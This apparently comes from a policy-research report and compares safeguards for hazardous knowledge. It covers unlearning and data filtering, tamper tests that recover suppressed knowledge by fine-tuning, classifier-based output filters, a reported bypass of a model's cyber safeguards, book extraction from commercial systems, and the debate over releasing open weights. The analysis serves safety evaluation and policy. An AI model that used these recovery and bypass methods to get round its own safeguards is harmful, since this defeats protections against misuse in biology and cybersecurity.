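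They got a different result for facts that they had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays, made it unlearn them and retrained it on some of them. With two of the three methods, its accuracy on the other birthdays stayed below 35%, not much better than the 31.2% that a model managed without ever having seen them. (With RMU, most of the birthdays came back.)

Results from TOFU and the news experiments in CoTaEval may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, because both test unlearning on text recently added by fine-tuning. A method could hold up well against retraining in those tests and still fail on biology learned during the model's original training.

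Inspecting a model's internal activity can miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that programs that extract answers from this activity, like the one Lynch and colleagues used, do badly on models treated with RMU, even though other methods still recover the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou list several more ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge, including one that took a single step of fine-tuning.

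Deeb and Roger's test also has a serious gap for cyber risk, because it needs facts that are independent of each other and so doesn't work for skills. Practice on some programming problems makes a model better at others, so an improvement after retraining wouldn't show that the model had the skill before. Deeb and Roger say their method can't evaluate an attempt to unlearn coding, and the same must apply to finding flaws in software.

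### The recovered share

The 88% figure is easy to misread. It is a ratio of two accuracies, and a model that guesses among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had recovered nothing would still get 25/80, or 31%, on this measure. A better measure is the share of the safeguard's effect that tampering undid:

recovered share = (score after tampering − score after safeguard) / (original score − score after safeguard)

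It is 0% if tampering changed nothing and 100% if the model is back to where it started.

Deeb and Roger provide a good case for trying it out, because they deliberately built a model whose knowledge was only hidden. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy was 98% at first, 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on other birthdays. The recovered share is

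(83 − 35) / (98 − 35) = 48/63 = 76%

The first half of the model still held all the knowledge, so the test should have recovered 100%. It missed about a quarter, so recovering 76% from another model wouldn't show that unlearning had removed the rest.

Sometimes knowledge returns without changing the weights. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models WMDP's biology questions, then asked the models to reconsider without saying whether the first answer was right. The table gives the accuracies and the recovered share calculated from them. The first two methods in each group also trained on a retain set.

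| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After a follow-up | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 66.9% | 25.4% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 66.9% | 25.7% | 48.0% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 66.9% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 62.8% | 25.5% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient difference | 62.8% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 19% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 62.8% | 32.1% | 29.2% | −9% |

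An ordinary user might send such a follow-up without trying to get around anything. For Llama, even an earlier, unrelated conversation raised the scores of models unlearned with the first two methods.

RMU looks much better here, though partly because it made the models less responsive. When Pan and Wang told the Llama model treated with RMU that an answer was wrong, it changed that answer only 18% of the time, whereas the original model nearly always did. When they ruled out its first answer, it chose correctly among the other three 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. Conversation therefore recovered very little knowledge, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from the Center for AI Safety's own RMU model by retraining it. A developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone from the weights.

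The recovered share can mislead in several ways, such as when the tampering itself gives away information. After Pan and Wang told Llama which of its answers were wrong, the version unlearned with NPO scored 69.7%, for a recovered share of 107%. But a model that guessed at random, then guessed again among the other three options whenever it was wrong, would get about half the questions right. The same help also raised the original model's score to 83.0%. If 50% counts as no recovery and 83% as full recovery, the unlearned model's recovered share is about 60%.

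The recovered share also becomes unstable when a safeguard has had little effect. Anthropic's filtering experiment lowered a model's WMDP score by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, so a chance variation of one point in the score would change the recovered share by 34 percentage points.

And some of what returns may not be hazardous knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored 39.9% on WMDP's biology questions by using clues in the options and ordinary science. In one published comparison, RMU took Zephyr-7B from 64.6% to 25.6%. If fine-tuning then raised it to 39.9%, the formula would give 37%, even if the model had recovered only its ability to take tests. (The filtered model was a different one, so this is only a rough guide.)

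### What further training did to filtered models

Filtering should do better on these tests, because a model can't recover knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning their models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

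The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers behind the WMDP questions, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this better than any of the other safeguards, by a factor of more than ten. The test was also longer than any of the earlier ones they compared it with. But the papers contain the answers, so the test measures how slowly a model learns and no longer separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

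When O'Brien and colleagues interfered with the filtered models' activations instead of their weights, the models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the options were hidden. The filtered models could also still use a passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this until someone fine-tuned the model. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood further training combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

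Two papers from late 2026 make the filtering result look less secure. The first, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), trained models with up to about a billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. It filtered out the most medical 20% of the training data, then measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. For the largest model, about 100,000 tokens were enough, which is roughly the length of the first Harry Potter book and about a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

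The two studies used different stopping criteria, which probably explains much of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict the next token of medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can get much of the way there by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts needed to pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models, and medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous biology.

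Glarou and Jaggi also tried to improve on filtering. At regular intervals during training, they ran gradient ascent on some of the documents they had removed, which made the model worse at medicine while it learned everything else. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, though still only about 20 novels' worth of text. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training increased the tokens needed by only about half. The advantage of suppression during training grew with model size, from three times for the smallest model to 20 for the largest, and the models lost little general ability.

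The second paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), directly challenges O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers made mathematically equivalent versions of the released filtered and unfiltered models, which give the same outputs but respond differently to further training. They then trained each for 293 steps on WMDP's biology questions and tested it on held-out ones.

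| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The equivalent version of the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. Rosati and colleagues could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing anything from it. They conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from how the weights happened to be written, and that filtering may provide little or none of it.

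That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A run of 293 steps can't show what would happen over 10,000. The filtered model was still six points behind on the held-back questions, although the margins of error are nearly that large. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model trained on several hundred of these questions could pick up shortcuts like this without learning much biology, and might well score between 45% and 54%. Repeating the experiment with the answer options hidden would show how much of the gain came from knowledge of biology.

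The mathematical argument in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about the target but can still learn it in a single step. Filtering can guarantee that a model has never seen a set of documents, but how fast it would learn from them depends on what else it knows and how its weights are arranged. Similarly, a chemist will get through an unfamiliar chemistry paper faster than a beginner.

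### Developers' claims and outside tests

Most defences for open-weight models are designed to keep the model refusing harmful requests after someone has changed it, not to remove its knowledge. The best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated tampering so that real tampering will be less effective.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering test on 21 open-weight models for *TamperBench*, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model complied fully and convincingly. They counted a test only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, because a model that has lost its abilities poses little threat even if it agrees to everything. Every model's highest harmfulness score was at least 0.74. In a smaller trial, models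 with 32 and 70 billion parameters resisted tampering no better.

TAR helped slightly, lowering the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the model's score on the general exam fell from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harm score for one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

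O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is expensive and delicate to run and earlier outside tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Yet *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes TAR as one of only two published methods that offered some resistance and had public models to test. Several newer methods were said to be better, but their developers hadn't released models, and the developers' own results showed that fine-tuning could defeat the methods.

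Developers of these defences tend to report much better results than outsiders find. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), their papers often describe models that resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, whereas in outside tests the best defences last for several hundred steps. Some of this difference is only a matter of units, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. (*TamperBench*, citing an earlier version of the same review, gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger.)

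The rest of the gap seems to come from differences in how strong the tests were. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened form of tampering, and it reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. When they used the full-strength version, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every defence in that experiment. A developer who had run only the weak test could have reported an excellent result in good faith.

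*TamperBench* measures whether a model refuses, not whether it knows anything dangerous. A filtered model might agree to every request but give useless answers, and Hossain and colleagues left filtered models for future work. So their results are strong evidence against relying on refusals in an open-weight model, but they aren't evidence against filtering.

### What a bounded test can certify

When a safeguard passes a tamper test, the result shows only that one team, with a certain amount of training on certain text, failed to raise a certain score past a certain level. The studies above suggest that these details matter. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, probably in part because of where they set the threshold for catching up, and in Rosati and colleagues' experiment an equivalent version of the same model learned noticeably faster. Rosati and colleagues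 add that a guarantee has to hold against the fastest form of tampering available, so slower attempts can't establish one, however many are tried.

The budgets so far have also been small. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion its models were trained on, and Glarou and Jaggi's longest runs reached 0.08%. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost on the order of a hundred dollars at a rental price of a few dollars per processor-hour. Passing such a test shows that a model can withstand an attacker with a hobbyist's budget, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how it would fare against an organization with a hundred times as much money.

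A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from tampering with models of this size. A shortage of data might, but only if the knowledge is missing rather than hidden. If a safeguard only suppresses knowledge, the person needs no hazardous material to undo it, since encyclopedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking. If filtering has kept the knowledge out, the person has to find documents that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues had an unusually good collection of such documents because experts had already picked out the papers behind the test questions.

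Collecting such papers takes expertise, and someone who knows which ones matter may not need much help from the model. This is probably the best argument for filtering as a protection against beginners. Filtering would be less of an obstacle to a group with one trained biologist, who could choose the papers once and have the model explain them to the other members. The need for fine-tuning skill is an even weaker barrier, because one capable person can retrain an open-weight model and pass it on to people who couldn't.

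Data is hardly a limit for cyber skills, because code, documentation and reports of known flaws are public and plentiful, and defenders need them to stay that way. None of these studies of filtered models covers computer security, so a developer can't use them to estimate how long such a model would take to become good at finding flaws in software.

The effect of model size is also unknown, because none of the filtered models in these studies had more than 6.9 billion parameters. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to undo filtering used on its own fell slightly as the models grew, from about 130,000 tokens for the smallest to 100,000 for the largest. If that trend continues, a frontier model would need less text to undo the filtering than any model tested so far.

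## Serving a model behind filters or releasing its weights

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check every prompt and answer with software that nobody outside the company can switch off, so it doesn't have to make the model forget anything. Developers already use such filters for both copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, but the two kinds of filter work very differently.

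### Checking output against a list

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that checks suggestions by matching text, without analyzing what the code does. The filter dates from June 2022 and, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), blocks suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring differences in spacing. It compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all the public projects on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. It also doesn't check against private projects or code hosted elsewhere. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, so programmers who turn the filter on lose few suggestions.

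Programmers can also allow matching suggestions and get a link to the original code and its licence. This often settles the copyright problem, because many licences permit reuse with credit. A link would not help with a dangerous procedure, because it would only make the answer more useful.

MemFree decoding, a method from Ippolito and colleagues, checks each token before adding it to the model's output. If the token would complete a run of tokens that appears in the blocked text, the method tries the model's next choices in turn until it finds one that would not.

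If the blocked text is the cookbook's line about dough that rises "about as fast as a cathedral", the software rejects the word "cathedral" when the model gets to it, and the model might write "church" instead. The check looks for unbroken runs of blocked text, so that one change also lets the next few words of the book through. Wei and colleagues tested MemFree in their takedown benchmark, CoTaEval, and found that the replacement was often just a misspelling, an extra space or a line break, which leaves the author's text practically intact.

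The table shows their results for news articles with Llama 2 7B. As before, the win rate is how often a method reduced copying more than another randomly chosen method did. The two win-rate columns cover different sets of methods, so win rates are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Win rate, memorized text | Win rate, text supplied by a search tool | Facts from blocked articles (memorized text) | Speed |
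|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 25.4% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| Instructions not to copy | 54.1% | 59.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 45.7% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 46.8% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | – | 40.5 | 0.53 |

MemFree did little to reduce copying of memorized text. The instructions, which go into a system prompt that the user doesn't see, did better than the other methods shown. Wei and colleagues tried six versions, three of them from real products, and report results for the best one. The model still sometimes copied long passages despite the instructions. The ranking also depends on the model. With the larger Llama 2 70B and text from a search tool, MemFree's win rate was 62.8%, while the instructions' was only 28.4%.

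R-CAD finds the blocked passage most similar to the prompt, calculates which tokens the model would produce with that passage in its context, and makes those tokens less likely. It nearly halves the model's speed. The fact score in the table assumes that R-CAD does not act on ordinary questions. When Wei and colleagues applied it to the article that contained the answer, the score fell to 5.7.

Ippolito and colleagues warned about near copies in the 2023 paper that introduced MemFree, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. A developer can partly fix this for copyright by also blocking near matches, but a model could give the same hazardous instructions in entirely different words.

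### Filters that judge meaning

A list of hazardous texts to block would itself be a collection of dangerous instructions, and it would miss paraphrases. Developers therefore use classifiers, smaller models that estimate whether the content of a conversation is dangerous, however it is worded.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system from Anthropic. The company wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks answers.

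Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% is an average over many different attempts, not the chance that any one of them works when repeated, so it can't be used in the earlier formula for the number of attempts needed.

This design's weakness was that it judged prompts and answers separately, because an answer can look harmless by itself and still be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. A single classifier that reads both together more than halved successful attempts in human testing, but needed 50% more computation.

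To reduce that, Anthropic added a first check that takes little computing. A simple program called a probe reads the activations Claude already produces while processing text and looks for signs of harmful content. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a classifier. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because a false alarm at the first check uses a little computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

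| | First system (2025) | Newer system (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Universal bypasses found | One, in a public contest | None in over 1,700 hours of testing |

A universal bypass is a single method that works for many different dangerous questions. The newer system still had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, counts only attempts by testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifier, so ordinary conversation doesn't artificially lower the failure rate.

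The two refusal rates are harder to compare. The first is imprecise because an increase of 0.38% is only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The second comes from a month of real use of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement is probably still real.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the classifier wrongly stops one harmless request in 2,000. If one request in a million is dangerous and the classifier catches it, it will also stop about 500 harmless ones. A company that treated every blocked request as evidence of bad intent would nearly always be wrong about the user.

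Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and people with more time or skill might find failures that its testers missed. Even so, the results suggest that the computing power such a classifier needs is no longer much of a reason to leave it out. The main drawback in 2026 has been that these classifiers block some requests from legitimate users.

### Stronger models and wider blocks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. The company had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to stop only the dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to a less capable model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards, which also cover computer security,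 would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That limit is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate reported for Sonnet 4.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a session may contain many requests, but Anthropic acknowledged making the new safeguards unusually broad. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, including people who never ask about biology.

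In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. But virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

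The announcement gives two examples of why this is difficult. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can recognize that a question is about venom or a virus, but it often can't tell why someone is asking. The 85% figure is only the reduction in how much the classifier blocks. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't give a rate for the ones it misses.

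We usually can't tell how much a filter lowers a model's performance, because models with different filters also differ in other ways. Anthropic made the comparison easier by releasing the same weights as Fable 5.1, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, with fewer. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that blocked tasks with no security content. Because the weights are identical, the gap can't come from a difference in knowledge.

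Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on its less capable Opus 5. As a model becomes more useful to attackers, each dangerous request that gets through can do more harm, so the company has reason to block more borderline requests. Improving the classifier can offset this only if it improves as fast as the model does.

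### The same request from attackers and defenders

Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. High-risk and low-risk dual uses fall between these. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems to find weaknesses. A hired tester and a criminal may send the same request, so whether it is acceptable depends on who is asking and whether they have permission.

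A better classifier can't solve this, because the information it would need isn't in the text. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, so that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards is more likely to get something low-risk than something dangerous. But honest programmers have these low-risk requests blocked far more often than attackers do.

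By November 2026, Anthropic had expanded its programmes for checking who its customers are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organizations doing beneficial work in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which is the same model with strong safeguards. This arrangement resembles the Center for AI Safety's proposal for approved professionals, except that the company doesn't need to produce a second model through training or unlearning.

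Identity checks have limits too. An approved organization may have a careless or dishonest employee, and an independent researcher without an institution may find it hard to qualify. Identity checks may still be the most practical option for cyber skill, because data filtering and unlearning both risk making a model worse at programming, while an approved user of Mythos can use the model's full ability.

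### What outsiders can test

Outsiders testing a commercial system usually see only its answers, not the probabilities behind them. If the system doesn't produce a page of a novel, the model may never have memorized it, the developer may have trained the model to refuse, or a separate filter may have stopped the output.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from four commercial systems. This is good evidence that a commercial model can memorize most of a novel and that the safeguards of the time didn't reliably prevent its extraction. It is stronger evidence than the disputed five-word matches discussed earlier because the measure counts only long stretches of nearly identical text.

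We can't infer from the study how a newer system would do, because it tested systems from August and September 2025 and developers have since replaced many models and filters. We also can't use it to rank the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each system and didn't try to recover as much text as possible. A model with a result of 4.0% may have memorized more of the book than that, since the system may have withheld the rest. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

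We can infer even less from these results about filters for hazardous knowledge. A company has more reason to invest in blocking help with a weapon than in blocking a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and the two filters detect different things. But in both fields, a tester who gets only refusals can't be sure whether the answer is still in the weights. If it is, the system's safety depends on a filter that outsiders can't inspect.

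### Withdrawing a model

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it serves. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

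According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic's tests found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the danger from this failure may have been small. But the company could have stopped a more serious failure in the same way.

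Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The developer can't see what these users ask, suspend their accounts, send risky questions to a weaker model or force an update. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

An open model therefore has to rely on safeguards in the weights themselves. As the tampering tests showed, fine-tuning quickly undoes most of these, and even a model that has never seen the hazardous documents can learn from them later. Safeguards in released weights also have to last longer than a classifier on a company's server, which has to work only until the next update. They have to withstand every new method of attack and every cheaper processor that appears for as long as people use the model.

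Attackers can also get into closed systems by buying access that people resell illegally. But a company that discovers a resold account can close it.

### What courts can do afterwards

Much of copyright law deals with what happens after somebody has copied a work. In the United States, an owner can send a notice to a website that hosts an infringing copy, and the site normally removes it. Wei and colleagues borrowed the word "takedown" from this procedure, though they noted in 2024 that most countries didn't yet legally require developers to offer anything similar for models. The developer of a closed model can add the work to a blocklist. If the model's weights have been released, a hosting site can delete the files, but the copies people have already downloaded will still contain the work.

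A biosecurity expert could send a similar warning about a dangerous model, and the host might act on it. But the expert couldn't list the exact text to block, and the few people who worry the expert most may already have copies of the model.

Courts can also award damages, which Ahmed and colleagues note can be substantial in copyright cases. Money is a reasonable remedy for lost sales, but it can't undo an epidemic. The prospect of paying damages might still make a developer more careful before release, provided that a victim could trace the harm to that developer's model. That would often be difficult, because people can run a model on their own computers without the developer having any record of it.

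If a model's weights are an infringing copy, a court could in principle order the most drastic remedy, destroying the model. That could remove a closed model from use, but with an open model the court would also have to find every downloaded copy.

In November 2025, the Munich and English courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain copies, and the Munich ruling was under appeal by January 2026. The first two American judgments, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that training can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the plaintiffs hadn't brought convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. One plaintiff was Richard Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, though Llama hardly memorized it.

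A final ruling that a model's weights are copies of the works it was trained on would give authors a claim against anyone who distributes the model. It would do little to contain hazardous knowledge, because copyright doesn't protect procedures and nobody owns that knowledge. A government export order worked much faster than a lawsuit in the case of Fable 5, but it worked because one company controlled all access to the model. The same order might slow further distribution of a model that people had already downloaded, but it couldn't bring back the copies they had.

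### Testing before release

One position is that developers should have to show that a model's safeguards withstand tampering before releasing its weights, because nobody can undo a release. *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* provide ways to test this. The argument is strongest for biology, where a single failure could cause a catastrophe and where data filtering is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

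It is hard to decide what should count as passing. In *TamperBench*, every open model complied with harmful requests after some form of tampering, so a strict rule requiring models to keep refusing would have blocked the release of all 21. Passing a looser rule might give little assurance, because the published tests of filtered models used budgets that a hobbyist could afford. A looser rule would also be hard to apply to computer security, where no published test has shown how to remove dangerous skills from a capable model while keeping the useful ones.

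OpenAI used a different standard in 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before the release, it fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that they remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added at most slightly to what existing open models could do in biology. This test is more informative than a count of refusals because it estimates how bad the result would be if the safeguards failed, but the estimate holds only if no one else ever fine-tunes the models more effectively than OpenAI did.

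### The benefits of openness

Supporters of open release can point to the research on memorization. Cooper and colleagues had the weights of 14 models, so they could measure how much of 200 books the models had memorized. Book authors know far less about what closed models have memorized. Open weights also help researchers test claims about hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, which let Rosati and colleagues challenge the claims about them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check in the same way what its filters removed from a closed model.

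The suspension of Fable 5 also supports releasing weights. Companies and researchers who relied on the model lost access for more than two weeks, including people who had done nothing wrong and lived in countries with no part in the dispute. Someone running an open model on their own computer can't lose it that way. Open models are also available to a security tester who hasn't qualified for Mythos, or a virologist whose questions trigger Fable's classifier.

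Refusing to release a model's weights also disadvantages people who intend no harm. This doesn't show that releasing the most capable models would be safe, and much of the benefit to research would come from releasing small models or giving outside testers private access to the weights of large ones.

### How much an open model adds

A third position is that an open model adds little risk because most of the information is already public. In this view, the risk that matters is marginal risk, the extra harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. The 2025 laboratory study by Hong and colleagues gives this position some support, since beginners with models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

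Anthropic uses similar reasoning for its closed models. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop it from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but not easier ones. In its draft scale for rating ways around the safeguards, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If a model had revealed the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the failure would have been severe, but the same failure would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

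The example also shows a problem with using marginal risk to justify open releases. Each new model changes the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each made attackers 10% more capable, each increase would look minor, but together they would make attackers about 2.6 times as capable, and nobody could withdraw the earlier models.

The best recent evidence from outside the laboratory is about computer security. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" combined with widely available hacking software that security professionals originally designed for authorized testing.

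The same account also offers support for the view that the added risk is small. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

But the attackers worked faster, searched more thoroughly and could run cheaply at scale. They could now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Marginal risk therefore has to include the cost and number of attacks as well as what an attacker can do, because an attacker with no new skills is still more dangerous if they can try many more targets.

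The NCSC's account isn't enough to decide whether developers should have withheld those open models. The NCSC also names illegal access to closed models as a source, and Martin doesn't say how many attacks used each. Without open models, some attackers would probably have bought access from resellers instead, paying more and running some risk of losing the account.

Evidence from computer security is a poor guide to biology, because an organization can fix a weak password the same day, while a population has no comparably quick way to become immune to a pathogen. The claim that public information is already enough for a malicious user has also become harder to defend for the most capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company was judging its own product, but acting on that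 judgment cost it revenue, because it turned away biologists who would have paid to use the model.

At the end of 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, an open model as capable as Fable 5 would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, and its developer could not put a biology classifier in front of every copy.
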